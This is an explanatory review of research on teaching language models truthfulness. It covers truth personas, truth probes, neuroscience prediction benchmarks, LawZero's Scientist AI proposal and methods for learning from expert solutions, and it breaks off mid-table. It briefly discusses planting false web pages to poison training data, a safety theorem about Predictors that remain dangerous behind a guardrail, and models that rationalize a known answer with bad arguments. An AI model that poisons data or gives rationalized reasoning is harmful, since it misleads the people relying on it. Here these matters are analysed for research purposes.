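A vote gives the wrong answer when most authors share a misconception. A model could still answer correctly if it had learned which authors to imitate. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that models do this. Authors who are right about vaccines are often right about other subjects, and may share features such as a formal style. On this account, a model learns to group such authors into a "truthful persona", infers from the prompt whether that persona is likely to be writing, and continues the text accordingly.

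Joshi and colleagues looked for this inference with a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property of the text from a weighted sum of a model's activations. Activations are the numbers that each layer of the model computes from the text so far. The researchers gave TruthfulQA questions to Alpaca, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, and trained probes on the activations it computed before it began to answer. The best probe predicted whether the answer would be truthful with an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of about 65%, which is better than guessing but far from reliable.

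They then fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to some of the questions and tested it on others about unrelated facts. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Fine-tuning on false answers instead lowered the share to 10%. Training on ordinary trivia questions brought no improvement, so practice at answering questions doesn't explain the gain.

The model may have learned to answer "no" more often, which is simpler than learning a persona. Many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, and "no" is often the correct reply. On 83 misconception questions from another source, fine-tuning on truthful answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Fine-tuning on false answers had a clear effect, lowering the score to 31%.

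In a second experiment, Joshi and colleagues trained small models on equations from simulated authors, with the author's name in front of each equation. Each of the four operators had a true and a false meaning. In one training set, some authors were mostly right about all four operators and another author was mostly wrong about them. In the other set, each of these authors was right about only two operators, with little overlap between authors.

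Both sets also included an author who was mostly right about three operators and never used the fourth. When continuing an equation by this author that contained the fourth operator, the model trained on the first set used the operator's true meaning, while the model trained on the second used the false one. A model could generalise from an author's record only if authors who were reliable on one subject tended to be reliable on others.

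Real documents rarely state how reliable their authors are, so a model has to infer it from style and content unless developers label the text by source. Even if the model correctly identifies the most careful authors in a scientific field, imitating them reproduces any mistakes they share.

### Internal signs of truth

A model's activations could separate true from false statements even when its answers do not. Marks and Tegmark (2023) reported a "truth direction", a single set of probe weights that distinguishes true from false statements on several subjects. A probe could succeed by relying on the wording of the statements, so *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares their results with those of a classifier given only the words. After training on comparisons of numbers, the probes reached 0.97 accuracy on statements about Spanish-English translations. The wording classifier scored 0.49, so the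 probes must have used something the model had learned.

The same re-check also found that probes trained only on statements that one number is larger than another failed on "smaller than" statements, scoring 0.07 in a 13-billion-parameter model and 0.55 in a 70-billion-parameter one. A score of 0.07 means that the probe was nearly always wrong. This would happen if it had learned to detect whether the first number was larger, which makes a "larger than" statement true but a "smaller than" statement false.

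Negation causes similar problems. Levinstein and Herrmann showed that an early set of truth classifiers failed on negated statements, and *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) traces such failures through the layers of a model. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, a probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" classified them almost perfectly from layer 4. But between layers 4 and 10 it got negated statements backwards, labelling "The city of Paris is not in Australia" false. In the middle layers it classified both forms well.

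Poulis and colleagues also found that truth directions were reliable mainly for recalled facts, and less reliable when the model had to do arithmetic or count items in a list to judge a statement. Judging scientific claims often requires this kind of calculation, so success on statements about capital cities is weak evidence that truth directions are reliable for scientific claims.

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) claimed a larger practical benefit. They tested five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. Choosing the answer with the highest probability gave 29 to 40% correct, while choosing with a direction computed from 50 labelled examples gave 72 to 81%. A direction computed from science questions didn't carry over to TruthfulQA, so it was not a general signal of truth. The high scores may partly reflect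 the wording patterns that Joshi and colleagues noticed in the same questions. The paper is now listed as *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, which suggests a much weaker conclusion.

A model's answer can also be less stable than a clear internal signal would suggest. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) selected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading context to the prompts, the model's accuracy on these questions fell to 33.8%.

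Even when a probe works well, the experiment doesn't establish that the model uses the direction the probe finds when it answers, or that the probe measures truth itself, as *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) acknowledges. Researchers label well-established statements as true, so a probe that detects what reliable authors accept would score just as well. To tell the two apart, researchers would need true statements that nearly all experts reject.

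### Predicting results in neuroscience

New experiments come closer to such a test because the training text does not contain their results. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, built BrainBench from 200 abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. For each abstract, neuroscientists wrote a version with a different result, for example by changing "decreases" to "increases". They did not change the background or methods, and they kept the text consistent.

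The researchers computed each abstract's perplexity, which is e^L, where L is the model's next-token loss on the text. They counted the abstract with the lower perplexity as the model's choice, without asking the model any questions. The models averaged 81.4% correct and 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%, while guessing would give 50%. Restricting the human answers to those with the highest self-rated expertise raised the neuroscientists' score only to 66.2%.

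Memorisation is an unlikely explanation. The models did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones, and a small model trained only on neuroscience papers that excluded the test items also beat the experts. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences with the altered result, so they must have been using the background and methods too. They were right more often when the gap in perplexity was larger. Base models did better than their chat versions, which suggests that the ability comes from pretraining.

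The test still has two weaknesses. An edited abstract may read slightly less naturally than the original, and a model may detect this when a person does not. The test also counts the published result as correct, so a model that has learned what neuroscientists tend to publish can score well even on findings that would not replicate. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), a follow-up, reports that models trained on reversed text also did well on BrainBench, and attributes this to general pattern learning.

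Patterns in past work are least useful for unexpected findings. Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, computed the perplexity of more than two million papers that appeared after the models were trained. Papers on end-of-year lists of breakthroughs had higher perplexity on average than other papers. The highest-perplexity papers were over-represented among both the most celebrated and the most discounted work. High perplexity therefore does not indicate error, and choosing the more probable result would be a poor way to recognise a breakthrough.

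Later tests are harder. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions drawn from experiments in physics, chemistry and biology published after March 2025. Some were multiple-choice, and others required a number or an explanation. The 15 models scored between 14 and 26%, and human experts scored about 20%. The best models still did slightly better than the experts, but neither group was accurate enough to guide experiments.

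The experts had a better sense than the models of which outcomes they could predict. They were right about 80% of the time on outcomes they considered highly predictable, and about 5% of the time on those they considered least predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time regardless of how they rated an outcome's predictability or their own confidence. This doesn't necessarily contradict BrainBench, because Luo and colleagues measured confidence from the probabilities of two given texts, while Sehwag and colleagues asked models to state it.

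Results in AI research support the same conclusion. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), models such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance at predicting which of two research ideas had worked better. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a data set of 11,488 pairs of ideas with known results. Models with 8 billion parameters could outperform much larger general models because they had been fine-tuned on the recorded outcomes of such pairs.

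### Scattered and shared errors

When authors make errors independently and in different ways, the errors are spread over many wrong answers. Suppose that 100 laboratory reports each state a formula for the period of a pendulum, which should be 2π√(l/g). Forty have it right, and the other 60 contain 20 different errors, such as a missing 2 or a missing root, each appearing in three reports. The correct formula is in the minority, but it is more than ten times as common as any single error, so a program that takes the most probable answer will get it right.

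If those 60 students had copied the same misprint from a handout, the program would repeat the misprint. A model may also reproduce errors that vary, if they follow a pattern. A faulty thermometer that reads 1 degree too high in cold water and 3 degrees too high in hot water produces many different wrong values, and a model can learn to predict them. Krestnikov's results suggest that such errors don't cancel as random ones do, although the evidence comes only from small models and arithmetic.

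Sometimes a whole field shares an error, as medicine did about the cause of stomach ulcers. For much of the twentieth century, doctors blamed most ulcers on stress and excess acid. As Zhang and Evans recall, the discovery that the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* plays a role at first met with scepticism or rejection. A model trained on the medical literature of 1980 would have found the mistake in most papers, including those by the most reliable authors, so neither a vote nor a truthful persona would have corrected it. Doctors changed their minds after researchers found the bacterium in patients' stomachs and showed that antibiotics could cure ulcers.

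## Changing the data and the objective of pretraining

Ordinary pretraining data doesn't distinguish sentences that report a measurement from sentences that repeat a common opinion. Medical papers from 1980, for example, were good evidence of what doctors believed about ulcers but much weaker evidence of what caused them. For its proposed system, Scientist AI, the Montreal nonprofit LawZero wants to mark this difference in the training data and then train a model to estimate what is true instead of which token comes next. Other researchers keep ordinary text and add rewards to pretraining, mostly for predicting that text better.

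### Separating claims from facts

The first step in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) is contextualisation, which turns each item of raw data into one of two kinds of record. Most items become "communication acts", which state that a particular source said something at a particular time. For example, the claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upward becomes a record that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ made this claim in 2025. The record is true even though the claim is false. Adding the speaker turns even "Hello!", which is neither true nor false, into a true record.

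Plain factual form is only for direct measurements, the outputs of computations that someone has run, proved statements, and hypotheses. A hypothesis such as "The Earth accelerates upward" can appear in this form as a statement whose truth the model has to estimate. Statisticians call that unknown truth value a latent variable, because the model has to infer it from data that don't show it directly.

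Claims in scientific papers would normally count as communication acts, and *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) puts them in the same category as tweets. But the boundary between communication acts and factual statements isn't entirely clear. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement. No instrument measures this directly, so someone has to decide that the evidence for it is strong enough. A designer making that decision about the cause of ulcers in 1980 could have recorded the wrong cause as a fact.

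Bengio and colleagues state requirements for contextualisation but give no finished algorithm. A working algorithm would have to find the sources of anonymous web pages, unmarked quotations and copied text across trillions of tokens. They expect occasional mistakes and suggest quality checks on the data and more cautious answers where its quality is in doubt.

### Why copies should not count as new evidence

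Source labels matter because agreement between sources is only strong evidence if they are independent. Suppose that a claim has a probability of 0.5 before the model has any reports about it. Two sources then assert it, and each is right 80% of the time, whether the claim is true or false. Each source would assert a true claim with probability 0.8 and a false one with probability 0.2, so each report multiplies the odds by 4:

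$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid\text{both reports})}{P(\text{false}\mid\text{both reports})} = \frac{0.5}{0.5}\times\frac{0.8}{0.2}\times\frac{0.8}{0.2} = 16$$

Odds of 16 to 1 are a probability of 16/17, or 0.94. Now suppose that ten web pages copy a single source. The pages would repeat the source's statement whether or not it was true, so they add no evidence, and the probability is 4/5, or 0.80. A model that treated the ten pages as independent sources would reach odds of 4¹⁰ to 1, more than a million to one.

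The difference is larger when sources disagree. If ten copies of one source assert the claim and two independent sources deny it, the odds that it is true are 4 × ¼ × ¼ = ¼, a probability of 0.20. A model that matched the frequencies in this text would assign it a probability of 10/12, or 0.83.

Many real sources are partly independent. If the second source copies the first half of the time and otherwise makes its own judgment, it repeats a true claim with probability 0.9 and a false one with probability 0.6. Its report multiplies the odds that the claim is true by only 1.5, which raises the probability to 0.86. A model would therefore have to estimate how much sources depend on each other as well as how reliable they are. Dates and matching wording can reveal copying, but researchers who learned from the same textbooks can share a mistake without copying each other.

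Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, apply this reasoning to an internet full of pages claiming that the Earth is flat. In ordinary pretraining, each page would make the model more likely to repeat the claim. With contextualised data, they argue, the pages would teach the model about the people who make the claim without necessarily making the claim more credible. The labels make this inference possible but don't guarantee it, since a model could also fit the records by learning how often each source says each thing.

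Language models already respond to source labels. According to *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), Khan and colleagues found that models consistently favour some named sources over others and that framing strongly affects them. Ashkinaze and colleagues attributed altered answers to real news outlets and distinguished the error of misjudging an outlet's reliability from that of judging it correctly but failing to use that judgment. They stress that credibility depends on the claim, so a single reliability score per source isn't enough.

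### The Predictor and the Explainer

The central part of Scientist AI is the Predictor, a neural network that receives a statement y and some context x and returns a probability that y is true. Its training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from combining a prior with the data:

$$Q(y\mid x)\;\approx\;P_n(y\mid x)=P_0(y\mid x,D_n)$$

Q is the Predictor, D_n is the set of n contextualised records, and P₀ is the prior, which gives more weight to causal models with short descriptions. In LawZero's example, the Predictor takes the sentence "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and outputs 0.05, the estimated probability that the sentence is true. An ordinary language model instead estimates the probability that the sentence appears in text. Developers can reward calibrated confidence after pretraining, whereas the Predictor would learn to estimate the probability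 of truth from the start.

A second model, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements that might help to answer a question, and the Predictor judges how probable they are. Suppose the question is whether an ice cube will sink in a glass of clear liquid. The Explainer might propose "The liquid is pure ethanol", since ethanol is less dense than ice. If the Predictor gives this statement a probability of 0.3, and gives sinking a probability of 0.99 in ethanol and 0.01 otherwise, the combined probability that the cube sinks is 0.3 × 0.99 + 0.7 × 0.01, or about 0.30. For harder questions, the system would sample several sets of statements and average the results.

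The Explainer is also used during training, where it has to include "X is true" among the possible explanations whenever a record states that someone claimed X. Other explanations might be that the author was joking or belonged to a group that shares the belief. The Predictor assigns each explanation a probability, and training adjusts these probabilities according to how well the explanations account for the records. In principle, this lets the Predictor learn about subjects such as history, where the data contain many claims and few direct observations.

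The paper's safety theorem assumes that Predictors that remain dangerous behind a guardrail are rare at every level of training loss, and that training does not greatly increase their share. Under these assumptions, the theorem shows that training is unlikely to produce such a Predictor.

### The argument for accuracy

The argument for accuracy starts from the fact that two people can contradict each other while the records of what each one said are both true. The posterior given these records is therefore a consistent target, even when the original text is full of contradictions.

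Bengio and colleagues then assume that the best explanations of the records will usually include facts about the world. If chemists in many countries report that a compound has a certain property, that property explains all the reports at once, while giving each chemist a separate motive would require a much longer explanation. The assumption is plausible when the reports are independent, but a shared false belief can also explain many reports at once. Similarly, in Krestnikov's experiments, a consistent false rule was no harder to learn than the true one.

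The next assumption is that, with enough computation, the Predictor's answers come close to the posterior on nearly all the questions that people ask it. Bengio and colleagues use this to prove that unjustified confidence becomes rare. For a chosen margin ρ, they count an answer as a failure if

$$Q(y\mid x)>1-\tfrac{\rho}{2}\quad\text{while}\quad P_n(y\mid x)<1-\rho,$$

or if the Predictor is equally overconfident that the statement is false. With ρ = 0.1, the Predictor fails if it gives a statement more than 0.95 when the posterior is below 0.90. In every such case, the two probabilities differ by more than 0.05. If differences that large become rare, these failures must become rare too. The proof is correct, but nearly all of its conclusion is already in the assumption, and it doesn't establish how much computation a real system would need.

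An accurate Predictor in this sense is close to the posterior, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the posterior can itself be wrong if the data are insufficient or the prior is poor. Even an exact posterior might have been wrong about ulcers in 1980. The proof also allows the Predictor to be overconfident on rare questions, which matter most for discovery. Bengio and colleagues compare this overconfidence to established theories that fail when experiments reach new conditions.

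The argument also depends on what meaning the model learns for factual form. On subjects with few direct observations, "X is true" might come to mean "reliable people would assert X", which would explain most of the records equally well. Truth probes have the same ambiguity. Bengio and colleagues reply that a wrong meaning would have to remain consistent with measurements, contradictions, paraphrases and translations, which would usually make it a more complicated explanation. When an audience member asked which part of the programme might be hardest, Bengio named this possible drift in meaning and said he could not completely rule it out.

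### Objections and missing evidence

Bengio and colleagues also answer the objection that moral and aesthetic claims may have no definite truth value. They reply that a record of who made such a claim is still definitely true or false, and they limit their accuracy argument to claims that have a truth value. Another objection is that nobody can compute an exact posterior over so many statements. They reply that their results describe a limiting case, and that a real system should leave a safety margin and withhold answers when it is too uncertain.

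Requiring the Explainer to put its reasons into words only partly answers the concern that a model may have knowledge its answers do not reveal, because the network could still contain information that never appears in those reasons. Bengio thinks a well-trained Predictor would at worst withhold information it contains, and that its confident answers would remain trustworthy. That conclusion depends on the same assumption about training as the accuracy argument.

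Attackers could also plant false text. When an audience member raised this, Bengio replied that uncertain material would go into the data as claims, with their sources. This prevents a planted page from counting as a fact, but one person could run ten websites under different names and make a single claim look like ten independent reports. The 2026 paper does not analyze deliberately manipulated data.

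An older criticism is about safety more than accuracy. In a 2026 interview for the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin raised the concern that people could easily turn a predictor into an agent by asking which action would most probably achieve a goal. Bengio agreed this is possible and said he is working on agents of this kind that would keep the Predictor's safety guarantees.

There is little experimental evidence on any of these points. In late November 2026, LawZero's *Research* page listed no test of contextualisation or of a trained Predictor. Its featured experiment instead found that existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could detect when researchers had disturbed their activations. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core parts of Scientist AI at scale.

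Bengio and colleagues suggest some tests that would not require the full system. Researchers could fine-tune an ordinary language model on contextualised data, then ask it pairs of questions that differ only in whether they concern X or someone's claim that X. They could also check whether its probabilities stay consistent across paraphrases and translations. It would be useful to find that the model gives low probabilities to popular errors on subjects where its training data contained almost nothing in factual form.

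### Rewards for predicting ordinary text

Reinforcement learning usually needs problems with known answers, which are scarce compared with ordinary text. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) take the answers from the text itself. The model reads the start of a passage, writes out some reasoning and predicts what comes next. The reward is 1 if the prediction exactly matches the next token or tokens, and 0 otherwise.

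The model is still trained to predict the text, including its choice of words. In one illustration, the passage begins "Electric force grows with charge" and the next word is "size". A model that predicted "magnitude" would get no reward, although the sentence would be just as true.

The researchers trained a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters on 4,428 competition mathematics problems and their solutions. They used a smaller model to remove tokens that were easy to predict, and sampled eight attempts at each remaining position. On new passages, the trained model predicted 45.1% of tokens correctly in the easiest of three test groups and 23.8% in the hardest. The original model, predicting without reasoning, got 41.6% and 20.4%.

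The training also helped somewhat on questions with reference answers. Accuracy rose from 68.9% to 71.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects, and from 36.1% to 39.0% on SuperGPQA, which has graduate-level questions. Within MMLU-Pro, physics rose from 80.0% to 82.5% and chemistry from 74.5% to 77.5%, while biology fell by half a point. These results come from training one model that could already reason on mostly mathematical text, so they don't show whether the method would work on a base model or with ordinary web pages.

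Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, tested a related method on base models and more varied text. The model writes a thought c before a token, and the reward is the amount by which the thought improves the prediction:

$$r(c)=\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t},c)-\log \bar p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

Here x_t is the actual next token, x_{<t} is the text before it, and p̄ is the prediction of a slightly older, averaged copy of the model that writes no thought. A thought that raises the token's probability from 0.2 to 0.4 gets a reward of ln 2, or 0.69, and one that lowers it from 0.2 to 0.1 gets −0.69. Unlike Dong and colleagues' reward, this one gives partial credit.

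Averaged over the text, this reward equals the reduction in next-token loss, so it can also reward a thought for helping to predict an error. If a quiz page contains the myth about blue blood, a thought that correctly identifies the page as repeating popular myths might raise the probability of "blue" from 0.70 to 0.95, for a reward of 0.31. A thought about how haemoglobin absorbs light would probably lower that probability and get a negative reward. Prediction and correct reasoning conflict less in a worked calculation, because the next token is often the result of a step, and correct reasoning is a good way to predict it.

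The researchers measured average scores on a set of mathematics and science tests before and after giving every version of a model the same post-training.

| Model | Pretraining | Average before post-training | Average after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | original | 30.3% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | more ordinary pretraining | 30.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | RLP | 36.0% | 42.5% |
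| Nemotron-Nano, 12 billion parameters | ordinary | 42.8% | 65.3% |
| Nemotron-Nano, 12 billion parameters | RLP | 61.3% | 68.1% |

Writing thoughts takes much more computation than ordinary prediction, so the researchers also compared training runs that used the same amount of computation. On the smaller model, RLP with 170 million tokens of text averaged 43.4% on a slightly different set of scores, compared with 38.0% for ordinary pretraining with 6 billion tokens. RLP also improved the model when the text came from general web pages. When the same researchers compared RLP with Dong and colleagues' method, again using equal computation, RLP averaged 42.9% and the other method 35.7%.

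Hatamizadeh and colleagues write that the gains compound with post-training, but in the larger model RLP's advantage shrank from 18.5 points to 2.8 after post-training. Its advantage in science also depended on how the model chose its tokens. When the model always took the most probable token, RLP raised the science average after post-training from 58.9% to 64.5%. When the researchers averaged four sampled runs, the model trained without RLP scored higher, at 66.9% against 64.8%. Much of the early gain may therefore come from practice at reasoning before answering, which post-training also provides.

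### Rewards for recorded facts

PretrainRL, which Liu and colleagues introduced in February 2026, has a training target closer to truth. It uses facts from Wikidata, a public database that links subjects to their properties, such as a city to its country. The researchers ask a base model many questions and record the wrong answers to which it assigns the highest probability. They then train it to prefer the database's answer to those wrong answers, regardless of how often each appears in text.

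The training uses direct preference optimisation, a method that compares the model with a frozen copy of itself:

$$L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(o_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_w)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(o_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_l)}\right]\right)+\lambda L_{\text{text}}$$

Here o_w is the correct answer, o_l is a wrong one, π_θ is the probability given by the model being trained, and π_ref is the probability given by the frozen copy. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β and λ are constants. The last term is the ordinary next-token loss on the correct fact.

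Without that last term, the model can reduce its loss while becoming less likely to answer correctly. Suppose the probability of the correct answer falls from 0.010 to 0.005, while that of a wrong answer falls from 0.20 to 0.02. The ratio of the first to the second is now five times as high, so the loss is lower, but the correct answer is half as likely. On PopQA, training on preferences alone reduced the accuracy of Qwen3-4B from 13.1% to 9.7%. The next-token loss alone raised it to 30.0%, and the two together raised it to 37.7%. The 14-billion-parameter version improved from 19.4% to 63.4%.

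However, Liu and colleagues describe no separate set of test questions. They trained on about 13,000 PopQA questions, three times each, and the test set was about the same size. The scores therefore probably measure how well the models learned the supplied facts, not whether they became more accurate on other subjects. Results on general tests were mixed. The smaller model's score rose from 14.5% to 17.2% on MATH, but fell from 83.6% to 81.0% on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and from 71.8% to 66.1% on BBH (varied reasoning tasks).

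The method can correct an error that is common in text if Wikidata has the right answer. But people also edit Wikidata, so a mistake there would become a training target. The facts in these experiments were short answers such as capitals, composers and materials, which a model can memorise without learning how to establish them.

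## Worked solutions as training examples

In several experiments on teaching models to reason, careful worked solutions by skilled people have been poor training examples, even though they show the steps to an answer, which a database entry leaves out. Text from other models has worked much better.

### What a solution for readers leaves out

One competition problem asks for all integer solutions of x² + 2y² = z². A textbook might begin with the answer,

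$$x=|2a^2-b^2|\,k,\qquad y=2abk,\qquad z=(2a^2+b^2)\,k,$$

and then prove it. A reader can check every line without learning where the formulas came from. The person who found them might have rewritten the equation as 2y² = (z − x)(z + x) and tried small cases. For the solution 1, 2, 3, the two factors are 2 and 4. For 7, 6, 11, they are 4 and 18. Both times, one factor is a square and the other is twice a square, which suggests the general form.

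In supervised fine-tuning on the textbook version, the model has to learn to write the formulas straight after the question, with no steps leading to them. As with the first step in Bachmann and Nagarajan's graph task, it can memorise the formulas for this equation, but that won't help with a different equation.

Skipped steps in worked solutions also cause problems. When a solution goes straight from an equation to its roots "by the quadratic formula", a human reader can do the missing algebra on paper. A model does only a limited amount of computation for each token, and training on such solutions means it has to learn to produce the roots without writing out the intermediate steps.

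### Human solutions and model traces for the same problems

Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, compared human solutions with a model's reasoning traces. They took 50 problems, including the equation above, from an online forum for competition mathematics. Volunteers who had competed in such contests, now students, professors and engineers, solved the problems and wrote down their thinking in great detail.

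The team then revised the solutions three times. Version 2 divided each solution into marked phases, with headings such as "But wait..." where an approach ran into trouble. Version 3 added simple special cases near the start. Version 4 put the steps in the order a person might discover them, because the researchers had noticed their writers often gave a conclusion before the steps that supported it.

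For the comparison, the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview generated 512 solutions to each problem. For each problem, the researchers kept one solution that reached the correct answer. They fine-tuned the base model Qwen2.5-32B separately on each set of examples. They then tested the resulting models on 256 other competition problems with numerical answers, using 64 attempts per problem.

| Training examples | Number | Pass@1 | Majority vote of 64 attempts |
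|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions, version 1 | 50 | 5.5% | 15.2% |
| Human solutions, version 2 | 50 | 5.0% | 13.3% |
| Human solutions, version 3 | 50 | 3.9% | 10.9% |
| Human solutions, version 4 | 50 | 4.5% | 13.3% |
| Solutions by a non-reasoning model | 4,953 | 11.5% | 14.5% |
| Traces by the reasoning model | 50 | 19.3% | 33.6% |
| None (a larger non-reasoning model) | – | 11.7% | 16.1% |

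The larger model in the last row has 72 billion parameters and specialises in mathematics. The 32-billion-parameter model beat it after fine-tuning on just 20 of the reasoning traces, with a pass@1 of 17.1%. The paper reports no score for the base model without examples, so it is less clear whether the human solutions did any harm. With 20 traces in its prompt and no fine-tuning, the base model scored 5.4%, about the same as after training on the human solutions.

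Length doesn't explain the gap. The human solutions were slightly shorter than the traces, but a set of traces averaging 2,400 tokens, shorter than any of the human sets, still gave 19.7%. The order of the steps can't be the whole explanation either, because version 4 corrected the order and scored only 4.5%.

Du and colleagues suspect that the mixture of writing styles made the human set hard to learn from. When they had a model edit version 4, the score rose to 7.8% with one set of instructions and 10.0% with another, which is consistent with this explanation. Alternatively, the traces may have been easier to learn because QwQ and the base model belong to the same family of models. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

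The answers in the traces didn't have to be correct. Fifty traces that ended in a wrong answer gave a pass@1 of 21.2%, slightly more than the 50 correct ones. Ten problems with five traces each worked as well as 50 problems with one each. Removing the ten most common phrases like "but wait" lowered the score only to 18.7%, and adding such phrases didn't help. The non-reasoning model in the table was told to write with doubts and corrections and was given 20 reasoning traces to copy from, but its solutions brought no improvement over the larger model.

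The traces therefore seem to have taught the base model to try an approach, check it and start again if necessary. They can't have taught it much mathematics, so it must already have known most of what it needed. The same traces brought no such improvement in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, perhaps because these models had less ability to draw on. Errors in the traces might start to matter with many more examples, but a set of 50 is too small to show this.

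### Rewriting an expert's solution

If the style of expert solutions is the obstacle, a model could rewrite them in its own style while keeping the mathematical ideas. Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026) developed a method for this, called DAIL, in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*. They intend it for problems that a model can't solve by itself, where reinforcement learning has nothing to reward.

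DAIL begins with two copies of the same model. The "student" receives only the problem, while the "teacher" also receives the expert's solution. The simplest way to rewrite the solution is to instruct the teacher to solve the problem as if for the first time, showing every step and never mentioning the expert's solution. This worked for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model without special training in reasoning.

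Reasoning models still referred to the solution, and they checked their work less because they already had it. For these models, the student proposes each token, and the program keeps it if the teacher gives it a probability of at least 0.8. Otherwise, the program draws a token from the teacher. Most of the text can then match how the student normally writes, while the teacher keeps it close to the expert's argument. Rewritten solutions to one set of problems were about four times as long as the originals.

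Rewriting adds a new kind of error, because a writer who knows the answer can reach it by a bad argument. A model that knows a ball falls 20 metres in 2.0 seconds could "derive" the time by dividing 20 by 9.8. Mendes and colleagues call these errors rationalization shortcuts. In an example from their paper, the model drops the irrational part of a result because the rest matches the expert's answer. Ordinary fine-tuning would teach the student to imitate these shortcuts along with everything else.

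To discourage this, DAIL uses a third copy of the model, the "negative reference". This copy sees the final answer, if there is one, and a list of intermediate results taken from the expert's solution, but none of the reasoning that connects them. It therefore tends to jump from one result to the next. Training makes the student's probabilities more like the teacher's and less like those of the negative reference:

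$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,r)}\sum_{t}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M_\theta(\cdot\mid x,r_{<t})\,\|\,M_{\mathrm{T}}(\cdot\mid r_{<t})\big)-\gamma\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M_\theta(\cdot\mid x,r_{<t})\,\|\,M_{\mathrm{NR}}(\cdot\mid r_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Here x is the problem, r is the rewritten solution and r_{<t} is the part of it before token t. M_θ is the student, M_T is the teacher and M_NR is the negative reference. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. The constant γ, which Mendes and colleagues set to 0.1, controls the strength of the second term.

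Suppose that at some point in a solution the teacher assigns a probability of 0.5 to starting a derivation and 0.5 to stating the result at once. If the negative reference assigns 0.9 to stating the result, the loss is lowest when the student assigns 0.56 to the derivation, so the second term is a mild correction. The term also depends on differences between the teacher and the negative reference, so it can't remove a bad argument to which both assign the same probability.

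Mendes and colleagues collected two sets of expert solutions. One has 417 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), all of which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed to solve in 32 attempts. Members of an online mathematics community wrote the solutions. The other has 669 Olympiad proof problems with solutions from the website of Evan Chen, a coach of the United States team. Training on the AIME problems gave these results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

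| Test | Problems | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@128 before | Pass@128 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-AnswerBench | 400 | 6.8% | 6.4% | 33.5% | 37.8% |
| BeyondAIME | 100 | 4.1% | 4.3% | 41.0% | 46.0% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 60 | 9.8% | 8.8% | 51.7% | 63.3% |

The trained model solved seven more of the 60 AIME problems than before when given 128 attempts, but did no better with one attempt. The method widened the range of problems the model could sometimes solve, which helps only if someone can check the attempts. Reinforcement learning on more than 40,000 other problems instead raised pass@1 on the AIME problems to 12.0% and lowered pass@128 to 41.7%.

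Mendes and colleagues got worse results when they fine-tuned the same model directly on the original expert solutions. It did very well on the training problems but worse than the untrained model on new ones. Fine-tuning on solutions the model had written with only the final answer as a hint also lowered its results. These findings suggest that both the expert's ideas and the rewriting are necessary. The contrastive loss improved results more than ordinary fine-tuning on the same rewritten solutions did.

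Training on the Olympiad proofs let Qwen3 reasoning models with 8 and 14 billion parameters match their earlier pass@128 results with about half as many reasoning tokens. There is less evidence of a benefit in science. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, pass@1 changed by about one percentage point or less. In a separate experiment, training on expert answers to health questions did not change the model's total score of 0.16 out of 1 on harder health questions, although the model took better account of context.

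### Inferring a reward from expert examples

DAIL still trains the model on finished text. When the model works on its own, it may make a mistake that no example contains, and it has had little practice recovering from mistakes. Inverse reinforcement learning instead uses expert examples to infer a reward, a score that is high for work like the expert's, and then uses that reward to train the model on its own attempts.

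In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) have one model play two roles. As the "policy", it reasons about a question and answers it. As the "critic", it sees this answer next to an expert's and has to say which is the expert's, or declare a tie. Their method, RARO, rewards the two roles as follows:

| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
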